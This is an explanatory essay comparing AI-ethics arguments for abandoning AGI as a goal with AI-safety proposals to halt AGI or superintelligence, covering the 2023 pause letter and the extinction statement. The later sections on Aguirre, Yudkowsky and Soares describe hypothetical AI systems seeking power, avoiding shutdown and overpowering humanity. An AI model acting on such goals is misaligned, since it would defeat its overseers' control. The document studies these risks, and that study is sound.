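# Calls to Abandon AGI and Proposals to Halt It: Where AI Ethics and AI Safety Agree, Clash and Cooperate

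## The two camps, their terms and the quarrel of 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it, and the people who want them to stop come mostly from two groups. AI-ethics critics focus mainly on discrimination, labour, data, surveillance and corporate power in the AI that companies build and use now. The AI-safety movement worries mainly that people will lose control of very capable AI, or that such AI will cause a catastrophe. Only part of the safety movement wants anything halted. The two groups have distrusted each other for years, and in the spring of 2023 they quarrelled publicly.

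### Who belongs to each camp

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, is probably the best-known AI-ethics critic. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google forced her out after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems trained on enormous quantities of text that underlie chatbots. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in 2021. Gebru's co-authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical-AI research at Google. At the end of 2021, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works independently of the large technology companies. Alex Hanna directs its research.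 The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York that studies the industry's concentrated power, belongs to the same camp.

These critics tend to trace a system's harms to the institutions that built and bought it. They ask whose interests the system serves, and favour regulation and a say for the people affected. Gebru objects to pursuing general-purpose systems at all. "We have to work context by context, community by community," she told an audience at Stanford, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

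The safety movement has different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. Much of its support came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its researchers study alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend), how to contain systems that misbehave, and how to interpret what goes on inside a model. Many of them work at the companies that build the models.

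For most of the movement's history, its members wanted to make powerful AI safe and did not try to prevent it. Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among them because they feared looking like Luddites, and that the taboo began to ease in about 2022. Groups that have since called for a halt include PauseAI, a protest group founded in Utrecht in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the former Skype executive Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The safety movement now includes both company researchers who test models for deception and protesters who want those companies to stop training them.

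The two camps mostly ignore each other in research papers. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields, so the separation is less clean than that figure suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to grade some 3,500 papers on how far they engaged with the other field, and 95.4 percent were classed as "disengagement". The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper can score at the bottom of the scale just by never mentioning the other field, so much of this is probably indifference. Only 32 papers were classed as "radical confrontation", an active effort to discredit the other side, which was more common among ethics papers.

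Many people fit neither description. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the two camps a caricature that people nonetheless act on. They also see much common ground, since both sides want regulation and think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

### Terms that the camps use differently

AGI has no agreed definition. One fairly low bar is matching people at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) sets a higher one, describing systems competitive with "humanity's best at almost any task". A system could meet the first standard well before the second. The FAQ document also concedes that scientists who work on AI every day are divided over the whole idea of AGI.

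Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that even "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or match faces. It is also unclear whether a system counts as AI when it does something that only people could do before, or only when it can do anything people can do. Definitions that appeal to human intelligence do not help, in her view, because that concept is itself ill-defined and the habit of reducing it to a single number comes from race science. A legislator who wanted to prohibit AGI would have to pick one of the thresholds above, and on Bender's account none of them measures anything definite.

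Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It is more advanced than AGI, and some proposed halts apply only to superintelligence.

The safety movement uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bristow and colleagues point out that ethics critics often use "existential" more widely, for whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community. The two senses came into conflict in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and begun to warn about digital intelligence, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. A coalition of advocacy groups responded with a letter, published by Free Press, rejecting the premise that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential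 threat".

Present harms are the damage that AI systems or their makers already do, such as discrimination, job loss, unlicensed use of creative work, or harm to children. Writers used to call these harms "near-term" issues and extinction a "long-term" issue. Häggström wants to drop the labels because many experts now expect decisive advances in AI within years. Bristow and colleagues add that discrimination is not going away soon.

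Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do today. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven form one bundle of ideologies, rooted in eugenics, that drives the pursuit of AGI.

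### The pause letter and the reply

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but not to stop AI development in general. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

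They also wanted things that would outlast the six months:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic
- auditing, certification and liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

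Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which eventually had 31,810 signatures. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested that the amount of computation in a training run could be used to measure this.

The letter opened with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to humanity. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper was among the dozen works FLI cited for this claim, but its authors did not believe language models had such intelligence. They replied through DAIR on 31 March. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and had proposed some of them, including watermarking, in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations.

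They wanted people to look at different harms. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them at greatest length, on the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information supply, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also attacked FLI's longtermism. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises their own demands as regulation aimed at transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

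Others whom FLI had cited also objected. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make climate change or nuclear war more dangerous. Critics also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark answered that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, that citing a paper did not imply its authors endorsed the letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

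FLI's staff answered critics on the same day as the DAIR reply, calling discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage "deeply concerning". That list overlaps heavily with DAIR's. The two sides still disagreed about emphasis, about whether "powerful digital minds" described anything real, and about who should choose the direction of the technology. FLI was less radical on the last question. It wanted a pause after which companies could go on more carefully, and it looked forward to a long "AI summer". Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wrote that the race to larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They saw it as a series of decisions that companies made for profit and that others could therefore refuse to accept.

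### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The list starts with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei).

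DAIR reissued its March reply that day. Dylan Baker, an engineer there, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms and to attend only to them.

Bender and Hanna answered that summer in an essay later printed in Scientific American as *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They described talk of extinction as a manoeuvre that drew regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They also based part of their case on the view that the language models of 2023 produced fluent text without understanding or reasoning.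 Their argument about regulators does not depend on that view, because an agency can neglect wage theft whether or not the models reason.

The executives' signatures did so much damage because signing the extinction statement committed them to nothing and could even benefit them. The pause letter would have delayed their companies' work by at least six months, but the statement contained no demand, deadline or rule. Bristow and colleagues list the possible benefits of such a warning. A chief executive who calls the technology a possible threat to the species also tells investors, customers and recruits that it is immensely powerful. Executives who explain the danger to politicians gain influence over the rules, and burdensome rules may keep smaller rivals out. A government busy with future machines also has less time for copyright, surveillance and pay. Bender and Hanna saw the same pattern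 in Altman's testimony to Congress and in the voluntary commitments, which they called "toothless", that companies made to President Biden a few weeks after the statement.

Gebru's dismissal was also part of the background to the quarrel. Google had pushed her out over a paper on the risks of language models, and two and a half years later the head of its AI laboratory signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

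None of this shows that the warning was false or that the executives did not believe it. Many academics also signed, and Hinton had given up his job at Google. FLI's staff read the companies' conduct more charitably, believing that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors. An executive who signs a warning and keeps training larger models fits either account, but the two accounts have different implications for policy. A rule that binds every company would free them all to pause if competition is what prevents it, whereas if the warning is marketing, a rule that the companies helped to write may be what they wanted.

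### Häggström's account of the hostility

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, found in 2024 that calls for the other side to leave the debate came "overwhelmingly" from ethics. He had set out to describe a symmetrical feud in which each camp accused the other of taking all the attention. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never minded the ethicists' work, but they were annoyed to hear that their own was pernicious and ought to stop. He also doubts that extinction warnings had crowded out the ethics field, since two preliminary studies from 2023 pointed the other way, though he does not call them conclusive.

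He admits that his explanations are more speculative. He suggests that ethicists mocked science fiction for so long that they came to believe AI safety was silly, and that a politics built around privileged and marginalised groups does not easily accommodate a danger that would kill everyone. He also blames his own side for arguing from the welfare of people living millions of years from now when it could have said that everyone now alive was at risk.

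The asymmetry seems real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of confrontational papers also supports it, although Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement. But Häggström says little about the resources each camp already had, and a group that believes itself poorer has a reason to complain more. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference meant to serve both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". That is one person's impression, and some in the safety movement dispute that such an imbalance exists.

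Häggström ended by urging the camps to unite against accelerationists, who want AI companies to race ahead with as little regulation as possible. By 2025 the camps' demands had moved closer, though there was little sign of reconciliation. FLI, which had once asked for a six-month pause, now called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen, who had disowned the pause letter, joined fourteen other researchers in a position paper against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of the field. Yet in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender was still describing the companies' warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power" that hid environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. She wants companies to drop a goal she considers incoherent and already harmful to pursue, while the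 halt advocates want them to stop because they may well succeed.

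## The AI-ethics case for giving up AGI as a goal

Gebru and Torres published the fullest version of this case in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that nobody can test AGI for safety and that the goal of building it descends from eugenics. Other critics argue that AGI is a bad target for a research field, or that companies use the promise of it to raise money and avoid regulation. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and most of them don't depend on whether AGI is possible.

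### Testing a system with no stated use

Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for and the conditions it will meet. An inspector who certifies a lift for eight passengers has not certified it as a crane. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres say that standard engineering principles work for systems with specific applications, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI'" cannot be tested appropriately. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

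1. To test a product for safety, engineers need a statement of its purpose and its normal operating conditions.
2. AGI is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, so nobody can write that statement.
3. Engineers therefore cannot test AGI for safety as they test other products.
4. Nobody should build a system that engineers cannot test for safety.
5. So nobody should try to build AGI.

The fourth step is a moral premise, which Gebru and Torres nearly state outright. They regard any attempt at an "everything system" as inherently unsafe, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

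The second step depends on the definition of AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an undated companion to the paper, collects several definitions that Gebru and Torres cite. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AGI as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which fits the argument exactly. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that beat humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition has a boundary, but it includes so many jobs that no test programme could cover them.

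Gebru and Torres also apply the argument to existing products. They say the pursuit of AGI has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe", even though none of them is AGI. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. The amount of training data makes the problem worse, because developers who want a model to do everything collect more data than they can inspect. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

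Testing a general system on a broad sample of tasks may not show whether it does what users need. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) points out that so-called holistic benchmarks are usually collections of separate specific tests, which do not always match those needs. A good average score is also weak evidence of how well the system will perform in a use that nobody thought to test.

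A better reply would be that people mostly use general models for particular jobs.

A hospital that wants a general model to draft discharge letters can test it on discharge letters, whatever else the model can do. The third step of the argument therefore applies to the model as a whole but not to this use of it. Gebru and Torres can answer that developers sell the model for every use and leave the testing to buyers, many of whom test nothing. But a rule about how companies sell general models could address that complaint. The argument is much stronger against a system that chooses its own actions in whatever setting it is placed, because nobody narrows its use before it acts.

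Their remedy is "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Globaia's examples are a tool that detects a crop disease and one that translates a particular language. (Some halt advocates instead propose "Tool AI", which they define by limits on its autonomy, generality and intelligence rather than by a stated use.) Gebru and Torres think the race to AGI deprives such projects of resources. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models did poorly in those languages.

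### The line from eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people think an untestable system is obviously worth building, and they look to history for the answer. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the human stock by having the "fit" breed more and the "unfit" less. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, gave the name "transhumanism" to the idea that humanity could transcend itself. From the late 1980s, organised transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering and other new technologies would bring about within one generation the improvements that Galton had expected from many generations of breeding. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, belonged to this community and wanted "transhuman AGI".

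They also trace the funding. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders approached him after a conference on the singularity, the moment when self-improving machines are supposed to overtake us. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic. Gebru had long suspected some connection with eugenics, but at a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she was surprised by how direct it was.

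The history is meant to explain both why researchers rarely question the goal of AGI and whom the resulting systems hurt. DAIR's page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI "as a result" of its origins. The paper cites approving references to Charles Murray, whose work it describes as scientific racism, and an internal effective-altruist metric that, by a former member's account, deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100.

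A goal's origin cannot by itself discredit it. Galton also gave statistics correlation and regression, and nobody proposes to stop using them. But if people pursue AGI because they inherited the idea from a circle they admire, the number of people pursuing it is poor evidence that it is worth pursuing, and they need to give another reason. The origin also matters if the old ideas survive, for instance if builders still rank minds on one scale and want more of whatever it measures, but this has to be shown from what they do now. The Murray and IQ examples are evidence of this kind, but they concern only some members of some communities. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these views.

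Other facts fit the history less well. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded AI as a field, was written in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, and already aimed at machines that could perform the most advanced human thought. The ideologies also don't seem necessary to explain the race today. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached a reported $10 billion by 2023, far more than any of the transhumanist or effective-altruist money, and Microsoft can want a return on it without sharing any of these ideologies.

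Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, criticizes the bundle itself in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan compares two men whom Gebru and Torres place in it: Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan grants that the label describes something real, since both men assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres infers too much about people's beliefs from the assumptions they share. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because someone who expects that AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they are a longtermist.

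Torres had already answered part of this objection. At the Truthdig event, they described two schools within the bundle, accelerationists and "doomers", who share a vision of the future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The bundle can therefore still describe a shared vision. Torres's answer gives less support to the claim that the bundle drives the race, because the same vision leads Andreessen to favor speeding up and Yudkowsky to call for a stop. The ideologies may well explain why some founders started their companies, and Brennan's examples do not refute that more modest claim. Brennan also mostly criticizes Torres's other writing and does not address the testing argument.

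Some critics of AGI share the worry about lumping. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions. They warned that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

### AGI as a target for research

Those three researchers later helped write the 2025 position paper against treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and its argument does not involve eugenics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though all six also exist elsewhere in AI research.

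- *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word and assume they share an aim. Journalists and company marketers repeat claims about AGI as though everyone knew what it was, while researchers disagree about what would count.
- *Supercharging bad science.* A vague goal makes it easy to claim success and hard to refute the claim. One team described a model that linked objects to their wider visual context as showing signs of "imagination", a word for a human faculty that the experiment may not have measured at all.
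- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Proposals for a "universal intelligence" do this when they leave out the question of which abilities are worth having.
- *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives pick the goal. OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work" suits a company that sells labour-saving software, which does not make it a good aim for science or society.
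- *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The authors count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and success on unfamiliar data, and say most papers never specify one.
- *Normalized exclusion.* The people whom a technology affects have no say in its goals. Reporters found that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that two companies set for a technology supposed to change everyone's life.

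"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" makes three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals, so that others can judge whether those goals are worthwhile and whether a system meets them. They should pursue many goals by many methods, and spread computing power more evenly among them. They should also give users, data annotators, other disciplines and affected communities a part in choosing the goals. History gives some support to the case for variety. Most of the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry bet on expert systems, which followed hand-written rules, but deep learning turned out to be the better idea.

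"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" considers keeping AGI as a goal but defining it properly. It credits a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues for graded levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of driving automation, and concedes that it cannot rule out a version that avoids the traps it describes. It still favours dropping the goal, because people like AGI for its single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the words "intelligence" and "general" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

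The paper concedes that disagreement over contested ideas such as privacy and fairness can be healthy, which matters more than it acknowledges. Its objection must then be that people hide their disagreement over AGI, and a good definition would bring that into the open. The rest of the case rests on the value of variety and the danger of hype. The paper cites research on how groups solve problems to support variety, but accepts that a single goal is sometimes right, as with climate change. It also gives examples of hype without measuring whether AGI research is worse than the rest of the field. If the field insists on one goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. Its authors would reply that there are established ways to check whether a tool helps a given group of patients or students, which is true, but those checks replace the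 broad goal with a specific one.

Giving up the term "AGI" might also change little, because a laboratory could stop using it and still train the same models. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, noted that people at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term, while many researchers pursue AGI as an implicit goal.

### A promise that justifies money and exemptions

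Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write for researchers, who may have little influence over what the largest companies build. The AI Now Institute begins its critique with those companies. In a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI, its researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. They say that anyone selling an earlier technical fix had to explain how it would solve the problem, while someone selling AGI need only assert that everything will change.

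Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for example, played down AI's harm to the climate on the ground that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of finding a solution. The institute objects that the obstacles are largely a lack of political will, international cooperation and material help for people who lose their homes, none of which a more intelligent machine would provide.

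The chapter describes how the promise of AGI helps AI companies. Investors keep paying for larger models, which favours the few firms that already control the data, computing power and routes to customers. Governments get an excuse to leave present systems alone, because it seems that the race will continue regardless and that another company will build AGI if this one does not. People who know how to build AI are also treated as experts in fields where they have never worked, at the expense of nurses, teachers and others who have. The chapter mentions a paper in Nature which reported that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for systematic errors.

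Bender and Hanna make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers, where they trace AI hype back to the Dartmouth workshop. In an extract, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they say that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep out Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. They also criticise the use of broad tests as proof of usefulness. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, they argue that building a system to pass multiple-choice medical exams is a poor way to make useful medical technology.

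Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* makes the critics' most concrete political claim. It argues that promises of AGI help motivate both Stargate, the huge American data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, and the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed that year. It advises readers who hear someone promise or threaten AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up.

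It is hard to tell how much the promise of AGI influences investment and legislation. Companies have other reasons to build data centres, such as paying customers, and legislators have other reasons to block state laws, such as rivalry with China or a dislike of regulation. Neither the institute nor Bender and Hanna show that the money or the moratorium would have failed without talk of AGI. Their stronger argument is against using the promise as a justification. If nobody can say what AGI is or when it has arrived, nobody can hold a company to the promise, and a legislature that grants an exemption in return for it cannot know whether the company kept it.

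Some of the critics' evidence is dated. The institute relied on a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it called the models of the time shallow. Models have improved enormously since then. *"The AI Con" Con*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, also rejects the charge of incoherence. It argues that general intelligence is the ability to reason well across several domains, and that AI already has some of it. That is a reasonable working definition, though it sets no threshold at which a system becomes AGI. If the critics underrated the technology, their complaint about power may become more urgent. The institute expects that AGI, if achieved, would further concentrate power in the firms that built it.

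### What the critics want stopped

Most of these authors ask researchers to change what they aim for or build, rather than calling for a ban. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the research community to drop AGI as a goal, and Gebru and Torres urge researchers and practitioners to build well-scoped systems. A laboratory could do either without a new law, but it could also ignore both.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want computing power divided more evenly, which would take resources away from AGI projects without ending them. The AI Now Institute attacks the case for spending heavily on ever-larger models, and Bender and Hanna attack the hype that attracts the money. The institute's AGI chapter does not call for a ban, and neither do Bender's remarks of May 2026, which repeat the charge of hype.

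At the Truthdig event in 2023, someone asked Gebru what policies people should support if they distrusted the pause. She wanted companies to disclose their training data and to use people's work only if those people opted in, and she wanted it to be harder to exploit workers. She said ordinary agencies could enforce much of this because the companies were doing the mundane things that corporations do. Her testing argument would support a stricter rule that might exclude AGI without mentioning it, by letting companies sell only systems they had tested for a stated use.

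According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This is broader than a ban on AGI and would presumably also stop much well-scoped work. Brennan complains that Torres criticised Yudkowsky for accepting the threat of military force but does not explain how anyone would enforce a moratorium without it.

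## The AI-safety case for halting AGI and superintelligence

Halt advocates want governments to forbid the pursuit of AGI, which most ethics critics only ask researchers to give up. Halt advocates expect AI companies to succeed in building AGI, and some think it would end badly even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), argues for stopping short of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

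### Closing the gates

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Plenty of software has one or two of these. A self-driving car acts on its own but does a single job, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beats any human at Go but can do nothing else. When he wrote, in March 2025, chatbots were general and fairly capable but mostly acted only on instructions. Only people had high levels of all three. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from combining them, because such a system can replace a person outright and pursue a goal in any field without anyone checking what it does.

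Aguirre's "gates" are the points past which developers would be building "full" AGI or superintelligence. Full AGI could do roughly all human intellectual work, unaided, at the level of top experts or better. This bar is much higher than the usual one of matching people at most cognitive tasks, so some systems that meet the usual definition of AGI would still be allowed, under regulation. To close the gates, governments would prohibit superintelligence outright and use limits on computing power and heavy legal liability to keep companies from building full AGI unless they can first show that they control it. Aguirre accepts that humanity might one day choose to reopen the gates and build controllable AGI, or even let machines run the world, provided that people decide this together and understand the technology far better than they do now.

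He starts with why companies race to build AGI. Ordinary AI tools make workers more productive, but AGI could replace them one for one. Wages make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and employers will pay much more to replace a worker than to make one more productive. Governments race too, because the first country to get AGI might gain a military lead that no rival could overcome. Nobody wants to stop alone, since everyone expects the others to carry on.

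Aguirre then argues that the race ends badly whether or not anyone can control the systems it produces. In the case where nobody can, he reasons that a capable agent with almost any goal does better if it has money and influence and avoids being shut down. Developers have no method for making a system care about what people want rather than just act as if it does. Even well-behaved systems could end up in charge, because a chief executive whose rivals use fast, excellent AI advisers has to follow such advice too, until the job consists of approving what the advisers recommend.

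If the owners do keep control, a handful of companies, or the governments that take them over, would hold more power than most states. Rival governments would anticipate this. Aguirre lists four ways for the race to end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the rest, the racers wreck one another's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks one side is very unlikely to win peacefully, because nuclear-armed states would attack or sabotage a rival rather than accept disempowerment. If several sides reach superintelligence together, they either lose control of it or face each other with enormously powerful weapons, so the remaining option is to stop the race.

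The argument is hard to rebut because solving alignment would answer only half of it. Someone who trusts engineers to make AGI obedient still has to say whom it should obey. The AI Now Institute, on the ethics side, also worries about concentrated power.

Aguirre is less convincing when he says that controlling a superintelligence is close to mathematically impossible. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors, and cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that says roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways to vary. But how many responses a controller needs depends on what it is trying to hold steady. Engineers can keep a river inside its banks without tracking every eddy. Unlike a river, a superintelligence might search for gaps in its controls, so the fern comparison may still be fair for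 a system that works against its owners. Aguirre concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

In an endorsement on the *Keep the Future Human* website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the essay in three points: building AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the benefits, and they can have those benefits without it. Aguirre expects controllable tools to provide nearly all of them. If some great benefit does require AGI, he thinks it is better to wait, because almost everyone could still enjoy it later, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime of a disease that AGI might have cured. Aguirre acknowledges that this loss is real. It grows with the length of the wait, which he cannot predict. His argument also does not support a permanent ban, because then nobody would ever get the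 benefit.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die. The two avoid the term AGI because people disagree about what it means, and they spend little time on dates. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its argument runs roughly like this:

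1. Someone will build superintelligence unless governments intervene. Companies are trying to, the profits would be huge, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics reserves high intelligence for brains.
2. Engineers grow these systems and do not design them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its future behaviour from the numbers.
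3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program "wants" to win. The program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, whether or not it feels anything.
4. The system will not want what its makers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans crave ice cream and Doritos. A machine trained to be helpful could likewise acquire odd goals that show only in new surroundings.
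5. A superintelligence with odd goals would have little use for people and would defeat them in a conflict. It could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons they had never imagined.
6. Developers would not get a second attempt. Like a fault in a space probe, the error might show only after launch, when nobody could fix it.

They conclude that nobody should build it, and they call for a treaty to shut down all research that could lead there.

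The most disputed claim is that developers will fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers to pause it, test the results and make changes, whereas AI companies can do all three and also need usable products. More importantly, they could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. They add that developers can learn little about an AI that could kill them by testing one that couldn't, much as engineers can learn little from tests on Earth about whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

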